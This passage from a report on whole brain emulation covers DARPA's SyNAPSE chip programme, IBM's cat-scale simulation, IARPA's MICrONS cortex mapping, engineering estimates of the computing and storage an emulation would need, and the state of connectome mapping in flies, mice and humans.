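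An agency may also fund a tool without caring about everything it makes possible. The same budget document reports that in 2011 researchers improved memory retrieval in animals by stimulating their brains in patterns, and found similar neural codes for long-term memory in different animals doing similar tasks. Such codes would interest anyone hoping to read memories from a scanned brain, but also anyone building a memory prosthesis like Ted Berger's, which needs no copy of the brain and could help soldiers with head injuries.

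### SyNAPSE and the TrueNorth chip

DARPA called for proposals for its brain-inspired chip programme, SyNAPSE (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics), in spring 2008, as the IBM computer scientist Dharmendra Modha noted in *SyNAPSE* (2008). Three groups competed, led by IBM, HP and HRL Laboratories, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009).

DARPA describes the aim as "low-power electronic neuromorphic computers that scale to biological levels". Such a computer could match a brain's size and efficiency without copying any animal's wiring. In the first phase, researchers built nanometre-scale, variable-strength electronic synapses and tested their usefulness in simulated circuits. They then moved on to single chips and multi-chip systems. DARPA also funded very large computer simulations so that designers could check their hardware before it was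 made.

The military funded this research mainly to reduce electricity use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while Roadrunner, a leading supercomputer of the time, drew about 3 megawatts, or 150,000 times as much. Gill Pratt, DARPA's programme manager, noted that troops carry heavy batteries and that weight severely limits the power available on aircraft. A more efficient chip might let a drone interpret what its cameras see without draining its battery. R&D World's *Learn, adapt, respond* (2011) gives as a second reason that unmanned systems could collect information but could process it only in ways their programmers had foreseen.

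IBM's chip, TrueNorth, appeared in August 2014. DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) lists one million electronic neurons, 256 million synapses, 5.4 billion transistors and a power draw of less than 100 milliwatts. In pattern-recognition tests, the chip used about a hundredth of the energy of conventional systems. It saved energy by keeping data close to the circuits that used it and by operating only when a signal arrived instead of running on a central clock.

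TrueNorth still had only 256 synapses for each neuron, where a real neuron can have thousands. In 2009 IBM had talked about chips with a million neurons and 10 billion synapses. TrueNorth had the million neurons but only about a fortieth of the synapses. Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take about 86,000 of these chips and up to 8.6 kilowatts, over 400 times what the brain uses.

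DARPA also suggested that neuroscientists could join many chips together to test models of neural networks. An emulation could be one such model, but only if its builders supplied the wiring data.

### The "cat-scale" simulation

The best-known result of SyNAPSE was a brain simulation that IBM announced on 18 November 2009. Modha (2009) reported on his blog that it had more neurons and synapses than a cat's cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It ran on 147,456 processors at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

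Each model neuron was a single point with one voltage and no branches. It added up its inputs, fired when the total was high enough, and fired less readily if the input continued. The synapses had four kinds of channel and could change in strength. The team based the wiring on statistics from a detailed study of cat cortex, so the model had roughly the right number of connections between each type of cell but did not reproduce the connections of any particular cat.

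The team fed in a stimulus shaped like the IBM logo and watched the activity spread from layer to layer. The model did not learn to recognise the logo, but the team found the pattern of activity very similar to recordings from real brains. The model also alternated between active and quiet periods, as brains do in sleep.

Accounts of the simulation's speed differ. Modha gave figures between 83 and 1,000 times slower than a real brain, so simulating one second of activity took between about a minute and a half and 17 minutes. Berkeley Lab, which took part in the work, called this "near real-time" in its announcement, *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu, 2009).

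The cat was the latest in a series of IBM simulations with animal names. The table below gives Modha's figures for them, and the last column is the computer's memory divided by the number of synapses.

| Label | Date | Neurons | Synapses | Memory (terabytes) | Bytes per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of a mouse | December 2006 | 8 million | 52 billion | 1 | 19 |
| rat | April 2007 | 58 million | 461 billion | 8 | 17 |
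| 1% of a human | March 2009 | 200 million | 1.97 trillion | 32 | 16 |
| cat | November 2009 | 1.62 billion | 8.61 trillion | 144 | 17 |

The memory per synapse, shown in the last column, barely changes. IBM went from mouse-scale to cat-scale simulations mainly by using bigger computers, and 17 bytes can hold only a few numbers about each synapse.

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne who led a rival project called Blue Brain, made this point much less politely. *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* (Burt, 2009) reports that he wrote to IBM's chief technology officer on 23 November, calling the announcement a "scam" and a "hoax". In a copy of the letter that jbenet (2012) posted online, Markram objected that the model neurons were points, without branches or detailed ion channels. He wrote that other groups had run similar simulations for decades, and that his own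 had used one with tens of millions of points to test a computer four years earlier. He added that existing software could run the same simulation on a large enough machine, and that it was unethical to call the result a cat.

Markram's claim about the software seems to be his weakest. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, told IEEE Spectrum that he doubted other simulators could handle 147,000 processors. He was impressed that the work was spread so evenly, with a difference of only 0.3% between processors. Chandler's department took part in SyNAPSE with IBM's competitors, so he had no obvious reason to flatter IBM. The simulation also won a Gordon Bell Prize, but that prize is for high-performance computing and is no evidence that the model resembled a cat's brain.

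IBM had conceded a lot about the name before Markram wrote. Modha stated in the announcement that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat", and that neuroscience could not yet provide a recipe for wiring up a cognitive system. He also corrected journalists who left out the word "scale", with limited success. Markram was right that the label would mislead people. Even Sejnowski (2010), a computational neuroscientist, wrote in *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* that Modha had announced a program that "simulated a cat brain".

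His complaint about the neurons is harder to judge. Blue Brain's neurons had branches and many kinds of ion channel, and Sejnowski described the two models as opposite extremes of simplicity and realism. Simple neurons run faster but may leave out something essential, while detailed ones need a huge number of measurements nobody has made. Sejnowski suggested comparing the models directly to see how much brain function the simple neurons lose. At the time, activity in both models looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like the behaviour of a cat. Neither model had senses, muscles or structures such as the cerebellum, which coordinates movement.

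In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published by Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung argued that Markram's criticism also counted against Blue Brain. He wrote that Markram had no clear way to measure success either. Blue Brain's neurons were more realistic, but the project had no connectome of the cortex to show how to connect them. Markram assumed that synapses form by chance where neurons' branches touch, but experimenters had already found exceptions.

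Seung's objection matters most for emulation because neither model copied the wiring of an individual animal. Both were therefore simulations in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, and more processors or better neuron models would not have made them emulations. IEEE Spectrum noted in 2009 that nobody could simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. The 2024 Berkeley model, which reproduced part of that reaction, used a complete wiring map of the fly's brain.

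### Why IARPA paid for a map of the cortex

IARPA paid for data on the brain's wiring through Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), which it launched in January 2015, according to Nextgov's *How Reverse-Engineering the Brain Could Help Machines Learn* (2015). Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"* puts the budget at $100 million and describes the plan as reverse-engineering one cubic millimetre of brain. In March 2016, the Allen Institute (2016) announced that its share was an $18.7 million contract, in a joint project with Baylor College of Medicine and Princeton University.

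IARPA's fact sheet *MICrONS* (2022) gives the aim as closing the gap between human intelligence analysts and automated pattern recognition. Nextgov lists three skills in which IARPA wanted "human-like proficiency". The first, one-shot learning, is learning to recognise something from a single example. An analyst who has seen one photograph of a new missile launcher may well recognise the next one from a different angle, while software of the time usually needed many labelled pictures. The second, unsupervised clustering, is sorting things into groups that nobody has named in advance. The third, scene parsing, is working out which parts of an image belong to which object.

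IARPA theorised that the cortex does these things with general methods that engineers could borrow. IARPA's *Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS)* describes the programme as a dialogue between data science and neuroscience, in which participants would ask a biological question, answer it with experiments, and use the answer to write better learning algorithms. For this they needed data on both the wiring of the cortex and its activity. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA is soliciting proposals for Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS) research* shows that the call for proposals had separate parts for collecting anatomical data and for reconstructing circuits from them. The second part included databases to align the reconstructed circuits with recordings of neural activity.

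An emulation project would need the same kinds of data but use them differently. Suppose researchers found that the cortex learns a new object from one example because a certain type of cell briefly makes nearby synapses easier to change. Engineers on MICrONS could write that rule into an ordinary artificial network and discard the map. Emulation builders would have to keep the map, including the strength of every synapse that affects behaviour, but could succeed without identifying the rule.

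The two projects would also have different criteria for success. IARPA would want to know whether the new software recognises objects from fewer examples, and the software could do that without working anything like a mouse. An emulation of a mouse has to behave like a mouse, whether or not it can analyse photographs. Even an exact model of a cubic millimetre of cortex could not meet the second criterion, because that tissue is a small part of the brain and has no eyes or muscles.

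MICrONS produced a detailed map of part of a mouse's visual cortex, which is valuable to anyone interested in emulation. But IARPA's reasons for funding that work would not necessarily justify mapping a whole brain. The agency would have had little reason to map the rest if a small sample had revealed the algorithms, and little reason to continue at all if engineers had reached the same performance without neuroscience. Someone planning an emulation would need a sponsor who wanted the emulation itself.

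### Military brain-computer interfaces

Armed forces in many countries fund research on brain-computer interfaces, but little of it has left the laboratory. In *Innovations Dialogue 2025*, published in 2026, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research summarises what experts told a conference in Geneva in November 2025. The medical work includes prosthetic limbs that wounded soldiers can control and feel, and treatments for post-traumatic stress. Researchers are also looking at brain measurements for selecting recruits, adjusting training to each trainee, detecting fatigue in combat and confirming identity before giving access to secrets. Others hope to improve alertness or memory by stimulating the brain, or to let people control uncrewed vehicles directly. DARPA is investing in ways to manage mental workload, spot targets and support decisions. The experts thought medicine, recruitment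 and training were the most realistic near-term uses, and that special forces would probably be the first to use the technology in operations. Interfaces still cannot decode complex thoughts, and those worn outside the skull are slow, noisy and inaccurate.

SyNAPSE, MICrONS and the interface work that UNIDIR describes give no sign that any defence or intelligence agency has paid for emulation as a goal in itself, though they do not rule out an emulation programme elsewhere, particularly a small or secret one. The loosely worded Chinese proposal of 2018 for a field of "military brain science" may still be the closest thing to a stated military interest in emulation.

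## Engineering estimates of a human brain emulation

No emulation programme exists to cost, so engineering estimates are the only guide to how large the job would be. Most multiply the number of parts in a brain by how many numbers describe each part and how often those numbers change. The result depends on which parts matter, and nobody knows that yet. Estimates of the computer needed to emulate a human brain therefore range from machines that already exist to ones that nobody can foresee building.

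The most detailed early estimate is in the 2008 roadmap, which grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. The Carboncopies Foundation, which plans a revised edition, describes the roadmap as a compilation of articles by people who attended. Sandberg and Bostrom called it a first draft and acknowledged that their methods might be weak, but they thought a weak estimate was better than none when so much could be at stake.

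### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail for modelling a brain, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala introduced at the workshop. Level 1, the most abstract, treats the brain as a few hundred modules that process information, like a conventional AI program. Level 2 is a map of the connections between brain regions. Level 11, the most detailed, includes quantum interactions between molecules.

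The table gives their figures for the levels in between. The last column shows when $1 million would buy a computer fast enough to emulate a human brain in real time. The earlier date is based on the price trend for supercomputers, and the later one on the trend for ordinary computers.

| Level | What the model includes | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
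| 3 | average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | single neurons that fire spikes | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | ion channels and voltages along each neuron's branches | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
| 7 | concentrations of proteins, activity of genes | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2048 or 2093 |
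| 8 | states of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 2052 or 2100 |
| 9 | where the complexes are inside the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 2063 or 2119 |
| 10 | every single molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |

Emulating a brain in more detail takes more computing power but less understanding of how the brain works. The mechanics of molecules are well known, whereas the builders of a model made of a few hundred modules would have to work out what each module does.

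An informal poll at the workshop produced a rough consensus that levels 4 to 6 would be detailed enough for emulation. Two participants were more hopeful about abstract models. Two others thought early emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9, but that builders could return to levels 4 and 5 once they understood the basics. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual brain, and that level 6 or finer was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels and chemical signals contribute. The poll is weak evidence, because the roadmap's acknowledgements list only 13 participants by name, several of them philosophers or economists, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are probably more optimistic about it than most neuroscientists.

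The level determines how fine the scan must be. The thinnest axons and the necks of the spines on which many synapses sit can be 50 nanometres across or less. To trace them, a microscope has to resolve details of about 5 nanometres. The workshop settled on voxels of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, where 50 nanometres is the thickness of a slice.

The level of detail also determines how much storage and computing an emulation needs. At level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁵ synapses at 8 bytes each, half to record which neurons are connected and half for the synapse's current state, for a total of 8,000 terabytes. For computing, they assume 10 operations per synapse and 1,000 updates a second. The product is 10¹⁹ operations a second, ten times the figure in their table, which seems to be a mistake. A tenfold error would move their projected date by only about five years, because they expected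 computing power per dollar to grow tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concluded that a human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 (electrophysiology) is enough. On the slower price trend, this is true only for a buyer with about $1 billion, for whom the estimated date moves from 2068 to 2049. These dates cover only the computer, and they assume that prices keep falling at the same rate for decades and that a brain scan is available to run.

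### How much data a scan would produce

If a microscope records voxels 10 nanometres on each side and stores one byte for each, scanning a cubic millimetre of tissue produces one petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of data. A millimetre is a million nanometres, so the cube measures 100,000 voxels along each edge and contains 10¹⁵ voxels.

At one byte per 10-nanometre cubic voxel, an image of a mouse brain, which has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, would take up 500 petabytes. An image of a human brain, at about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would take up 1.2 zettabytes (1.2 million petabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues allow two bytes per voxel, so their estimates are about twice as large, at roughly 1,000 petabytes for the mouse and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for the human. The workshop's voxels of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres have nearly the same volume as a 10-nanometre cube, so they would give almost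 the same total.

Voxel size affects the total much more than the number of bytes per voxel. With 25-nanometre voxels, the total for a human brain falls by a factor of about 16, to between 128,000 and 180,000 petabytes, but the thinnest axons might be impossible to follow. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite compression methods that shrink the images by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce the 1.2 zettabytes to a little over 9,000 petabytes.

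The images would take up far more storage than the model built from them. Once software has traced the neurons, most voxels are no longer needed, because a long stretch of axon is reduced to a few numbers and the empty space around it is left out. The roadmap's level 4 model needs 8 petabytes, about 150,000 times less than the uncompressed human scan. A project could delete each block of images after tracing it, but it could not then go back and correct mistakes.

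Imaging speed was a harder limit than storage in 2008. The best method for whole slices collected about a million voxels a second. At the workshop's resolution, one microscope working at that speed would need about 30 million years to image a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom thought microscopes with 1,000 electron beams might be within reach in ten years, but a thousand of those machines would still need about 30 years.

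### How much computing the model would need

The number of synapses in a human brain is uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The calculations below use the lower figure and 10¹¹ neurons, or 1,000 synapses per neuron.

In the cheapest scheme, the computer updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If each neuron fires once a second and each update takes 10 operations, the synapses need

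10¹⁴ × 1 × 10 = 10¹⁵ operations per second.

If the computer instead updates every synapse every millisecond, whether or not anything has happened there, the total is a thousand times higher:

10¹⁴ × 1,000 × 10 = 10¹⁸ operations per second.

A simulation can reduce computation by updating each synapse only when a spike arrives. This works if the synapse behaves predictably between spikes. Many synapses weaken when they fire repeatedly and then recover. If the recovery follows a known curve, the program can wait until the next spike to calculate how far the synapse has recovered. But if the synapse also responds to neuromodulators, or to voltage changes in the branch it sits on, its state may change at any time and the program has to keep checking it. The amount of computation this method needs also depends on how often neurons fire. Zanichelli and colleagues report average rates of 0.5 to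 4 spikes a second in human recordings, and 10 to 20 or more in some neurons during tasks.

The neurons themselves also need updating. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formula for a common arrangement, in which neurons follow a clock but synapses wait for spikes:

cost = a × N/Δt + b × F × N × p

Here N is the number of neurons, Δt the time between updates, F the firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron, while a and b are the number of operations for one neuron update and one spike delivery. If a and b are both 10 and Δt is one millisecond, each term is 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the total is 2 × 10¹⁵. A fully event-driven program, which updates neurons only when spikes arrive, would save little because each neuron receives 1,000 spikes a second and would need updating about once a millisecond anyway.

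So far each neuron has been a single point, like those in IBM's cat-scale simulation. In a real neuron, signals can interact within a branch before they reach the cell body, so one neuron may do the work of a small network. To capture this, modellers divide the branches into short compartments and treat each one as an electrical circuit, with the membrane as a capacitor and the ion channels as resistors that open and close. The standard equations for this, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, take about 1,200 operations per compartment for each millisecond of activity. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an accurate model needs roughly one compartment for every synapse. For a human brain, that makes

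10¹⁴ × 1,200 × 1,000 = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

This is 60,000 times the computation that point neurons require for a brain with the same wiring and activity. No plausible correction to the number of neurons could change the estimate as much.

A more detailed neuron model does not always produce more realistic firing. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a comparison by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who counted how many known firing patterns and similar features each model could reproduce. A basic model that only sums its inputs and fires reproduces 3, using 5 operations per millisecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations reproduce 19, using 1,200 operations, while Izhikevich's own simplified model reproduces 21 with only 13 operations. If such simplifications worked for whole neurons with branches, they could reduce the computation needed for an emulation by a factor of about a hundred.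 But his model imitates the pattern of spikes without representing the ion channels that produce it, so it could not predict the effect of a drug that blocked one of those channels.

Some other additions would need surprisingly little computing power or storage. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a body would take about 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a convincing environment several times that. Tracking the electrical fields in the fluid between neurons would add about 10 terabytes of storage. Including glial cells would increase the storage requirement at least tenfold if they process information in fine detail, though they change over seconds and so would need less frequent updates.

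Modern estimates count memory and data movement as well as operations, because processors often sit idle waiting for data, a problem engineers call the "memory wall". At 8 bytes each, 10¹⁴ synapses take up 800 terabytes. A computer that updated all of them every millisecond would have to read those 800 terabytes a thousand times a second.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that even a mouse brain model with simple neurons needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single graphics processor can easily handle the operations, but the largest they mention has only 0.288 terabytes of memory. Schons estimates that a model with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20 graphics processors for a mouse brain and 20,000 for a human brain, and expects the human model to run slowly even on that many.

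### Data as the bottleneck

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for scanning facilities were most likely to hold emulation back. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues instead found that the main problem with existing models is a lack of measurements, especially recordings and wiring maps from the same animal.

The 2008 roadmap described computers of the time as clearly powerful enough to simulate the brains of snails, ants and fruit flies, and saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation immediately. Nobody has produced a faithful one since. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, more than six times as many as the worm *C. elegans* has, yet there is still no convincing digital worm. A shortage of computing power cannot explain this. The cause could be a shortage of data or a poor choice of level of detail,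 since the simple neurons that ran on those chips may leave out something the worm depends on. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right without better data.

The last obstacle to emulation also affects how much warning the world would get. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that if it is computing power, emulations of larger and larger animals should appear over many years as computers improve. If it is interpreting scans or modelling neurons correctly, powerful computers will already exist by the time someone solves it, and progress from simple animals to complex ones could be fast. They also expected money to help less with gaps in scientific understanding than with a shortage of machines.

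### What the 2025 estimates assume

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the work by Zanichelli and colleagues, puts the cost of emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Fruit flies, bees and small fish have brains of this size. The summary suggests that such emulations could arrive within the decade.

Mapping the wiring would probably take up only a small part of the budget. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* puts the cost of a finished wiring map at about $100 per neuron for brains of this size, or roughly $14 million for a fruit fly. The rest would go to recording activity, identifying molecules, building models and repeating the work in several animals.

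The schedule depends on neural recording improving quickly. To sample every neuron in a fly brain 200 times a second, a microscope must collect about 28 million measurements a second. According to Schons, today's best optical recordings follow a million cells about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. The similar rates make the estimate look reasonable, but those recordings come from mice, and techniques often do not transfer between species. Schons reports that recordings in the fruit fly have covered only about 1% of its neurons.

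For a mouse, the same sampling rate would require 14 billion measurements a second, 700 times the current record. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* reports that data collection has grown roughly fivefold per decade since the 1980s, and at that pace closing the gap would take about 40 years. Light also penetrates only a short distance into brain tissue, so the gap may never close. The plan for larger brains is therefore to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behaviour, then predict the behaviour of mouse and human neurons from scans alone. No one has shown that this works. Schons calls any generalisation to larger brains speculative, because the evidence so far comes from animals a few millimetres long.

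The cost figures for larger brains are correspondingly rough. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists a mouse emulation among projects costing $1 billion or more, and a human emulation among those costing $10 billion or more, as an international effort that might begin in about a decade or later. These figures are headings in a list of ideas for funders, and the summary does not break them down. It also gives $100 billion as the budget threshold for a human wiring map alone, so the $10 billion should be read as a minimum. The $100 billion works out at little more than $1 per neuron, which the report gives as a goal for 2030. Schons puts the present price for mouse neurons at more than $1,000 each.

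The estimate also assumes that the work can be organised as a single coordinated project. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts global funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year, divided among many small grants. An insect emulation would need a large share of one year's total. The estimate comes from people who want to attract that money, and the summary says that potential funders could have an "outsized impact". Advocates of a large project have an incentive to give a low price and an early date. That does not make the figure wrong, but nobody has yet carried out a comparable project against which to check it.

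### The required level is unknown

Critics can fairly object that these totals are too uncertain to be useful for planning, because nobody knows what level of detail an emulation needs. The roadmap's computing estimate rises from 10¹⁵ operations per second at level 3 to 10⁴³ at level 10. The earlier estimates that Sandberg and Bostrom collected also vary widely. They include about 10¹⁴ from the roboticist Hans Moravec, 10²³ from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who counted protein molecules as computing elements, and 10²⁸ from the physicist Jack Tuszynski, who counted the switching of tiny tubes inside cells.

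The estimates disagree partly because they are of different things. Moravec worked out how much computing a machine needs to match the image processing in the retina and scaled it up to the whole brain. His estimate is for a machine that does the brain's work by any means, and an emulation, which copies the brain, could need far more. There is also little evidence that an emulation has to track individual molecules. If the level of detail required is between 4 and 6, as most of the workshop thought, the range narrows to between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵.

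Emulating a human brain at level 6 would take ten million times as much computing as at level 4, a gap of 25 to 45 years on the roadmap's price trends. A level 4 emulation would need about as many operations per second as today's largest supercomputers perform, and data is plausibly the main obstacle. A level 6 emulation would need millions of such machines, and computing would be a bottleneck again. The 2025 diagnosis that hardware is no longer the problem is therefore in doubt, because it depends on fairly simple neuron models being good enough.

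The usual reply is that experiments on small animals can narrow the range. Zanichelli and colleagues propose a "detail-first" strategy, in which researchers collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish larvae and flies. They could then remove features from a detailed model one at a time. If a fly model predicts new behaviour equally well with and without its glial cells, for example, builders have a reason to leave them out of the next model. Another proposal is to record from mouse neurons, map the receptors on the same cells' synapses after death, and find the smallest set of molecules that predicts each synapse's strength.

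The largest supercomputers are already fast enough for such tests, even at a demanding level of detail. A fly has about 100 million synapses, a ten-millionth of the number the roadmap assumes for a human. If the computation required scales with the number of synapses, emulating a fly at level 6 would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second, which those machines can reach. But the molecular measurements such a model needs do not exist, so data would be the obstacle here too.

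Tests on small animals can probably show that some levels of detail are too coarse for larger brains, but they are less good at showing that a level is sufficient. If emulating a fly required modelling protein concentrations, it would be reckless to assume that emulating a human did not. But a human emulation might need them even if a fly emulation worked without them, since human neurons have different shapes and have to hold memories for decades. Short tests can also miss slow processes. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation meant to run for only a few days could leave out the growth of new neurons, which takes more than a week. A fly model that passed every test over an afternoon might therefore still lack the processes that preserve human memories for fifty years.

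## Scanning a brain and mapping its wiring

Researchers are further ahead in mapping the brain's wiring than in recording its activity. To map the wiring, they have to preserve, slice and image the brain, line up the images, trace the neurons, correct the tracing, and label the cells and synapses. They have mapped the whole nervous systems of the roundworm and the fruit fly. In mammals, they have scanned blocks of about a cubic millimetre and have yet to correct most of the tracing.

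### Preserving and slicing the brain

Researchers preserve a brain by pumping chemicals through its blood vessels as the animal dies. The chemicals fix the tissue, holding its structure in place. The researchers then remove the brain and stain it, usually with osmium or another heavy metal, to make cell membranes stand out under an electron microscope. Poor preservation can distort or break the neurons' finest branches, and no later step can restore them.

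Large pieces of tissue are harder to stain evenly because the stain soaks in slowly. The outside of a thick block can be dark while the middle is still pale. *The Mind of a Mouse*, a 2020 commentary in the journal *Cell*, lists uniform osmium staining of nearly a cubic centimetre of tissue among the hurdles to mapping a mouse brain. Fixing a large brain is probably easier than staining it, since blood vessels carry the fixative close to every cell. But blocked vessels, a real risk in a person who has been dead for hours, would leave patches of tissue unfixed.

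One way around the staining problem is to cut a fixed brain into slabs and stain each separately. Zanichelli and colleagues report that samples 1 mm thick routinely give good results, but that smooth slabs become harder to cut as brains get bigger. A human brain, about 167 mm long, would make at least 167 slabs, some 140 mm across. Software would then have to match up every axon that crossed a cut.

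For electron microscopy, the tissue has to be thinner still. Many teams cut sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick with a diamond knife. The thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres wide, so losing one or two sections can remove the only evidence of where an axon went. Other teams leave the block whole and image its surface, then use an ion beam to remove a layer 5 to 20 nanometres deep and image the new surface. This avoids handling thousands of fragile slices, but it destroys each layer after imaging, so teams cannot image it again.

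Scanning a brain in enough detail to show its synapses destroys it. Electrons barely penetrate tissue, so every part of the brain has to be cut into a thin slice or exposed as a surface. Light can show single cells in a living brain, but only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 mm, because tissue scatters it. X-rays go deeper, but the dose needed to show a synapse can damage the sample. The chemicals used to prepare the tissue are also lethal, so the patient would die even if the imaging did no harm.

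### Imaging and alignment

The fastest electron microscopes sweep many beams across a surface at once. Zeiss had built one with 61 beams by 2015, and current models have 91. Their peak speed is 3.6 billion voxels a second, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the long-run average, including sample changes and downtime, at 100 to 200 million. That average is 100 to 200 times the speed that Sandberg and Bostrom reported in 2008.

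Twenty microscopes running at 200 million voxels a second would take about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so the same microscopes would take nearly 10,000 years. Finishing in ten years would require about 20,000 microscopes, and an advanced one costs between $0.5 million and $10 million.

Software then has to align each image with its neighbours, because slices stretch, fold and shift. Zanichelli and colleagues call misalignment a dominant cause of later tracing errors. The best methods leave as few as 0.06% of neighbouring images misaligned. At that rate, a stack of 25,000 slices would still contain about 15 bad joins, and a long axon might pass through several of them.

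Gaps between blocks of tissue cause a similar problem. International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* quotes Michał Januszewski of Google Research on how his team handled them in its latest fly map. A generative AI model fills in each gap so that the tissue looks continuous, which makes it easier for other software to follow neurons across. The filled-in tissue may look convincing but connect the wrong neurons, so somebody has to check that the neurons on either side match.

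### How one tracing error spreads

Once the images are aligned, segmentation software decides which voxels belong to the same cell. Google's flood-filling networks, for example, start from a single point and add neighbouring points until they have filled the whole neuron. Sometimes the software breaks one neuron into pieces (a split) or joins two separate neurons (a merge).

Even very rare errors can ruin the tracing of a long axon. An axon 1 mm long passes through 50,000 images if each is 20 nanometres from the next. If the software makes an average of one error per 100,000 images, it will trace about 61% of such axons correctly. If it makes one per 10,000, it will trace fewer than 1% correctly. Some human axons are far longer, running from the top of the brain to the lower spine.

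A single split can remove many synapses from the map. In the hypothetical feeding circuit described earlier, cell A makes 40 synapses on a motor neuron and cell B makes 10. A split near A's cell body would leave all 40 of A's synapses on a stray fragment. In a model built from this map, the motor neuron would respond only to B.

Merges can do more damage because they add connections to the map that do not exist in the brain. Suppose neurons A and B each receive signals from 1,000 neurons and send signals to 1,000 others. Joining A and B by mistake creates as many as two million false routes, half from A's inputs to B's outputs and half from B's inputs to A's outputs.

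Proofreaders correct these errors by checking the images, with software suggesting where to look. According to Schons, this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches. In early work, before automatic segmentation, tracing even a fly neuron by hand took about 11 hours.

Proofreading also leaves gaps, even in the most complete map of the male fly's central nervous system. In *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) estimate that proofreading took 44 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron. The team checked every fragment with more than 100 synaptic connections and believes it found essentially every traceable neuron. But it could assign both ends to proofread neurons for only 40.1% of synaptic connections. It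 assigned 94% of the sending ends but only 42% of the receiving ends. The missing receiving ends are presumably on small fragments that nobody has attached to a neuron.

A "complete" connectome has nearly all the neurons but may lack more than half of the connections between them. A model could compensate for random losses by strengthening every remaining synapse, but if some types of neuron lose more connections than others, the model's balance between excitation and inhibition will be wrong.

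Labelling adds further errors. Software finds the synapses, but in the male fly about 18% of those it found were false, and it missed about 19% of the real ones. Software also predicts which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. People then sort the neurons into types by shape and connections. Berg and colleagues distinguished 11,691 types and matched 97.5% of the neurons to types in earlier fly maps. This suggests that anyone trying to emulate a generic fly can combine measurements of the same cell type from different animals.

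### The maps so far

The first connectome, of the roundworm *C. elegans*, was published in 1986. The biologist Gerry Rubin arrived in 1971 at the Cambridge laboratory that produced it. He recalled in the *International Business Times* article that his colleagues had bought a giant computer to trace the neurons, but took about two years to realise it was nowhere near powerful enough. They instead printed the images on photographic paper and traced the neurons with coloured markers. According to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, the map took more than ten years. It combined tissue from several worms, so it was not a map of any individual.

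| Map | Published | Volume | Neurons | Synapses | Labour or state of proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 1986 | whole nervous system | 302 | several thousand | over ten years, traced by hand |
| Fruit fly larva | 2023 | whole brain | 3,016 | 548,000 | complete |
| Adult female fruit fly | 2024 | whole brain | 139,255 | 50 million | over ten years |
| Human temporal cortex | 2024 | 1.05 mm³ | about 16,000 | 150 million | 104 neurons proofread at release |
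| Mouse visual cortex (MICrONS) | 2025 | 1 mm³ | about 120,000 | 523 million | about 1,700 axons proofread |
| Male fruit fly, with nerve cord | 2025 (preprint), 2026 | 0.082 mm³ | 166,691 | 125 million | 44 person-years of proofreading |

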